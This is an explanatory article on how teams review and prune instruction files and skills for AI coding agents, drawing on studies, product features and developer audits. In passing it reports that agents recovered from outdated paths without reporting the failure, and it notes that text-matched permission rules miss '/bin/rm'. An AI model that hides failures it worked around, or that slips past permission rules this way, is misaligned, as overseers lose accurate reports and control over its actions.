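| Written by a model | The 138 new tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers | The 138 new tasks | +2.4% | +19% |

Any of these changes in success could be due to chance, but developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones. The 19% is an average over the four models' costs per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cost rose from $1.15 to $1.30.

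The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains part of the cost. Eight of the 12 files written by developers contained an overview of the project's folders, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder and that people should include only minimal ones.

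Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects. The 288 scored runs gave these success rates:

| Guidance about the project | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md added to the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages that the agent could open | 55.6% | 52.9% |

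The differences are no larger than chance would produce, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. By Khatri's own estimate, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-percentage-point difference, and detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri also examined four tasks that agents had narrowly failed. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. AGENTS.md contained no fact that would have prevented this. Khatri reran two of the four tasks, 36 times in total, and adding AGENTS.md never turned a failing task into a passing one.

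One line in the AGENTS.md file of opshin, a compiler, may have saved time, however. It warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run without guidance and 2.4 times with AGENTS.md, and the average run fell from 45 minutes to 34. This comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex was no faster with the warning.

An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which Khatri cites, found that Codex finished sooner and wrote fewer tokens with AGENTS.md files. Khatri attributes this to the mechanics of adding text to a prompt, but a longer prompt would not by itself shorten a run. Warnings like opshin's are another possible cause.

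Expert-written skills have produced much clearer gains. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, the original skills added about 15 percentage points on logic questions and 9 on medical calculations.

### Why the results differ

Khatri suggests that studies disagree because guidance can change the result only on tasks of middling difficulty, and those tasks differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were of middling difficulty for only one of them. This could explain why two small studies of single agents disagree, but it explains less about the results of Gloaguen and colleagues, who tested models from three developers on 438 tasks.

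The content probably matters more. A skill for a medical calculation can supply the formula that the task requires, while a general instruction file often repeats what an agent can find in the code. Microsoft (2026) likewise says that a skill that repeats what the model already knows only takes up space in the context. Anthropic advises developers to use most of CLAUDE.md for "gotchas", the surprising facts about a project that its files don't make obvious.

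The studies also measured different things. Both experiments on instruction files counted a task as solved if the code passed behavioural tests, which rarely check conventions. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment, a correct written standard tripled the use of the better practice, but many of those decisions would not have affected test results.

The average value of a file is therefore a poor guide to the value of any single line. The same file could contain Opshin's warning about slow tests, which saves ten minutes a run, and an overview of its folders, which only adds to the cost. For each line, a reviewer has to ask what agents would do differently without it.

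### Four review policies

The most cautious policy is to edit the instruction file line by line. Anthropic advises developers to review their instruction files periodically for outdated or conflicting lines and to aim for fewer than 200 lines per file. *Read this before deleting your AGENTS.md* (Yoon, 2026), written for the product analytics company PostHog, suggests deleting any line if the reviewer can't name the failure it prevents. This rule is quick to apply, but maintainers often forget why a line is there, so the rule will also remove some lines the project still needs.

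Deleting instruction files and rebuilding them avoids having to judge each old line. According to Yoon, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recommends deleting CLAUDE.md every six months. *Audit your Agent files* (Osmani, 2026) describes the official advice as deleting CLAUDE.md, skills and hooks every couple of months and rebuilding only what matters. The argument is that models improve faster than people revise their files. Anthropic's large cut to Claude Code's system prompt supports deleting instructions about general behaviour, but not facts about a project.

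Osmani reports that developers fear removing instructions will lower quality, and that they lack an easy way to restore them. Chakrabarti's data partly support that fear, since instructions that restated earlier ones often restored something a rewrite had cut.

*I deleted 24 Claude Code skills and only 9 came back* describes one such clean-up, which took half a day and also cut CLAUDE.md from 246 lines to 123. The developer made a backup first because an earlier reset had disconnected the agent's memory files, and it had taken a while to notice.

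A team can test a deletion before making it. Anthropic's *Debug your configuration* describes a safe mode that starts Claude Code without CLAUDE.md, skills, hooks and other customisations. If agents do equally well on a week's typical tasks in safe mode, the team can rebuild its configuration from very little. If they do worse, the team can't tell from safe mode which line the agents needed, because it turns everything off at once.

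A third policy is to review an instruction when the thing it describes changes. PostHog learned the value of this in summer 2026, after it began using a merge queue, a service that tests finished changes and adds them to the main code in order. It added a line to AGENTS.md requiring agents to use the queue and forbidding the usual merge command. A couple of days later, staff paused the queue to fix failing tests and forgot about the line.

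Agents had the wrong instruction for 21 hours. One engineer's change was stuck for 10 of those hours, and another engineer spent 45 minutes finding the cause. If the procedure for pausing the queue had included a reminder to check AGENTS.md, it might have prevented this. But a review triggered by a change depends on someone connecting the change with the instruction, and people often don't.

The fourth policy is to replace prose with software, such as the hooks and permission settings that Anthropic recommends for security boundaries. These need review too. Claude Code's permission rules match the text of a command, so a rule against "rm", which deletes files, doesn't block the same program under its full path, "/bin/rm". A hook that blocked PostHog's merge command would also have been wrong while the queue was paused, but it would have produced an error immediately, which is easier to notice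 than a change waiting in a stopped queue.

Tests can also catch errors that people introduce when they edit a file. PostHog runs its installation agent on about 40 sample apps, and a second agent grades the results. Yoon recommends a simpler version for other teams, in which they save the prompt behind each agent mistake in a file and rerun those prompts after every edit to AGENTS.md. The saved prompts can go out of date too.

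The policies work well together. The shop could turn its prohibitions into hooks, update a line whenever the code or policy behind it changes, and read the remaining lines from time to time. It could reserve a full rebuild for a file that nobody understands anymore.

### What /doctor checks

Claude Code's /doctor command does part of this work. Until July 2026 it only printed a report. According to Anthropic's *Week 28 · July 6–10, 2026* (2026), it can now also fix what it finds, after asking for confirmation. It looks for unused skills and plugins, text that appears in both a developer's local CLAUDE.md and the project's, and content that Claude could work out from the code.

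A newer option, "/doctor prompt-audit", examines the instructions themselves. According to Anthropic, it looks for lines written for older models, references to missing files or commands, and contradictions between files. By default it covers instruction files, skills, stored commands and subagent definitions in both the project and the developer's personal folder. It proposes edits and applies them only on request.

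On PostHog's website project, /doctor recommended cutting about 350 of the 1,780 tokens in AGENTS.md and turning off three plugins and three skills. It estimated a total saving of 6,000 tokens per session, most of it from outside AGENTS.md.

Yoon points out that /doctor could not have caught the line about the merge queue, because the queue's state was a GitHub setting and not part of the code. It also could not catch an outdated refund period in the shop's instructions if staff enforce the period by hand. Anthropic's documentation of the command gives no figures for how many outdated lines it finds or how often it is wrong.

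Its advice to remove whatever Claude can work out from the code also needs judgment. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two more calls per run when it had to work out pyflow's test command itself. A short line that saves every agent a search may be worth the tokens it uses.

Other products clean up their skills based on usage instead of content. According to Nous Research, Hermes Agent checks its stored skills every seven days by default, once the agent has been idle for two hours, and archives those that have gone unused for a long time. It can also use a model to merge similar skills, but this is off by default. Usage is a poor measure of correctness. The shop's skill for closing the yearly accounts could be correct and go unused for 11 months, while agents load the stale refund skill every day.

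### Two developers' audits

Osmani, who maintains a public collection of skills, runs /doctor every few weeks and reviews the agent's memory separately. Each time, Osmani reconsiders whether each instruction should stay. Osmani's CLAUDE.md files had grown past 200 lines, with overlong examples, text that repeated README files or skills, and a new rule for every mistake an agent made.

*I Found 85 Problems in My Agent* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes a much more thorough audit of Wiz, a personal agent, after about ten months of development. Jozefiak first read the 18 core files line by line and commented on anything that seemed outdated or repeated. The agent then checked each claim about the system by testing whether the path existed, the command ran or the tool was still installed.

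The most serious errors turned up in this reading. One guide instructed the agent to log in to a critical system with a password, although the system accepted only keys. A program meant to carry session notes forward had not run for three months because its input file's format had changed. One rule appeared in four files.

The 85 problems in the title came from the second part. Five agents searched the remaining documents with a list of every system Jozefiak had retired, and they reported a file and line number for each finding. Jozefiak writes that none of the 85 would have broken the system. Three more agents made the corrections, and checks on real tasks then caught an edit that had broken the program that reads the memory file.

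Shortening one file also helped others. The working memory file went from 103 lines to 38, and a planning document that included a copy of it went from about 450 to 63. Jozefiak now runs a weekly scan for references to retired systems. Such a scan would miss the shop's line about money because it doesn't mention a retired system.

Jozefiak believes that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, had hidden the problems by working around them. This fits the experiments with outdated paths, in which agents usually recovered from a failed lookup without reporting it. But Jozefiak didn't run the old and new models on the same files, and agents in other experiments followed outdated conventions. Good results from a strong model are therefore weak evidence that its instructions are correct.

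Both accounts come from single developers, and neither establishes how much the audits improved the agents' work.

### A worked review of AGENTS.md

Suppose the shop's AGENTS.md has eight lines, and a developer asks five questions about each: what claim it contains, whether anyone can check that claim, why someone added the line, who owns it now, and what agents do in trial runs without it.

The line "Store all money amounts as floating-point numbers" describes the code, so the developer can check it against the payment service and the database. Both use integer cents, except for some refund code that agents wrote while following the line. The file's history shows that the first developers added the line when they built the shop. The payments team, which is now responsible for this subject, confirms the switch to cents.

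The developer then deletes the line in a copy of the project and gives agents ten small tasks that involve money. Suppose they use cents in seven runs and copy the faulty refund code in three. Deleting the line would be better than keeping it, but correcting it should work better still. The developer changes it to "Store all money amounts as integer cents: $19.99 is 1999", runs the ten tasks again, and searches the skills, notes and code for copies of the old rule.

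The table gives the whole review. The findings are invented, but they resemble cases from the studies.

| Line in AGENTS.md | Claim and check | Reason and owner | Trial runs without the line | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store all money amounts as floating-point numbers. | False: the database uses cents | Original design; payments team | Three of ten use the wrong format | Correct |
| Run the payment tests with "pytest tests/payments". | False: the folder has moved | Agents used to guess the command; payments team | Agents need two more calls | Correct |
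| The full test suite takes 25 minutes. Run only the tests you need. | True: a timed run takes 27 minutes | Agents kept running every test; testing team | Six of ten run the full suite | Keep |
| The website is in web/ and the payment service is in payments/. | True: both folders exist | Part of a generated first draft; no owner | No difference | Delete |
| Save product images 1,200 pixels wide. | True: the page templates expect this width | Blurred pictures; design team | Wrong sizes, but only in image tasks | Move to a rule for the image folder |
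| Format code properly. | Too vague to check | Unknown; no owner | No difference | Move to an automatic formatter |
| Do not upgrade the payment library. | Not in the code: the developer asks the payment partner, which now supports the new version | The partner's old system; payments team | No difference | Delete |
| Never write a card number to a log. | A rule, so the code can't refute it | Customers' security; security team | No violation in 20 runs | Keep, and add an automatic check |

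The line about images can move into a rule that Claude Code loads only when an agent works with matching files. Anthropic also recommends wording that someone can verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". Once a formatter sets the indentation automatically, the shop needs neither instruction.

The last line stays even though agents did nothing wrong without it. A small trial can show that a line is useful, but it can't prove that a rule against a rare, serious mistake is unnecessary. If agents broke the rule in 14% of runs, a trial of 20 runs would still have no violations about 5% of the time.

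The trials in the table also measure the behaviour that each line governs, such as the number format or the number of full test runs. They do so because, going by Khatri's estimate of 120 to 200 tasks, a team that measured only the overall success rate would need a very large trial to detect the effect of a whole file, let alone one line. The developer can skip a trial when the answer is already clear, as with the test command that points to a missing folder.

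A team can record each line's reason, owner and last check in CLAUDE.md as block-level HTML comments, so that next year's reviewer has them. Claude Code removes these comments before it loads the file, so they use no context unless an agent opens the file with its reading tool.

Wyrework's *Our AI agents' rulebook keeps growing* (2026), an article that a small consultancy's AI agents wrote with its owner, describes a mistake in retiring rules. The company at first struck out retired rules and added a note to each, so its files got longer and agents still read the old rules. It now moves retired rules to a dated history file, and one agent is responsible for retiring rules.

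### How often to review

None of the studies of instruction files and skills described so far compared review intervals. The intervals people recommend, from Jozefiak's weekly scan to Cherny's six months, are habits and product defaults.

A simple calculation can still help a team choose. Suppose a review takes K hours, a file gains λ wrong lines a month, and each wrong line causes D hours of rework a month until someone corrects it. D is the documentation debt from the shop's first example. If the team reviews the file every T months, a line that goes wrong between reviews stays wrong for T/2 months on average. The monthly cost of reviews and rework is then:

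K/T + λDT/2

Frequent reviews make the first term large, and rare reviews make the second term large. The sum is smallest when:

T = √(2K / λD)

Take the earlier file of 30 statements, each with a 0.5% chance per month of becoming wrong, so that λ is 0.15. If a review takes two hours, the best interval depends on how much harm a wrong line does:

| Rework from one wrong line | Best interval between reviews |
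|---|---|
| 1 hour a month | About 5 months |
| 5 hours a month | About 10 weeks |
| 30 hours a month, as with the shop's line about money | About 4 weeks |

Osmani's few weeks and Cherny's six months could therefore both be sensible for different files. The number of runs matters as much as the rate of change, because D grows with every agent that loads the line. If the shop runs four times as many agents, it should review the file twice as often.

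The formula assumes that a review finds every wrong line and that nobody corrects one between reviews. It also treats all lines alike, although the shop could check its rules about money and customer data every month and its naming conventions twice a year. For an error that could leak card numbers, average hours of rework is the wrong measure, and the shop should rely on an automatic check that runs every time.

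Automatic scans are worth running much more often than full reviews because they take little staff time. If reading a scan's report takes five minutes, K is 24 times smaller than for a two-hour review, and the best interval is about five times shorter. Jozefiak's weekly scan and occasional full reading fit this pattern, although a scan finds only some kinds of error.

Teams can also collect reports between reviews. At the end of each run, PostHog asks its installation agent what information would have prevented errors or wasted steps. Other agents group the answers and confirm that a problem is real before they try to fix it.

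Some errors are too short-lived for scheduled reviews to catch reliably. PostHog's instruction about the merge queue was wrong for 21 hours, so a monthly review would have had about a 3% chance of catching it. The person who paused the queue was in the best position to correct the instruction and could have done so immediately.
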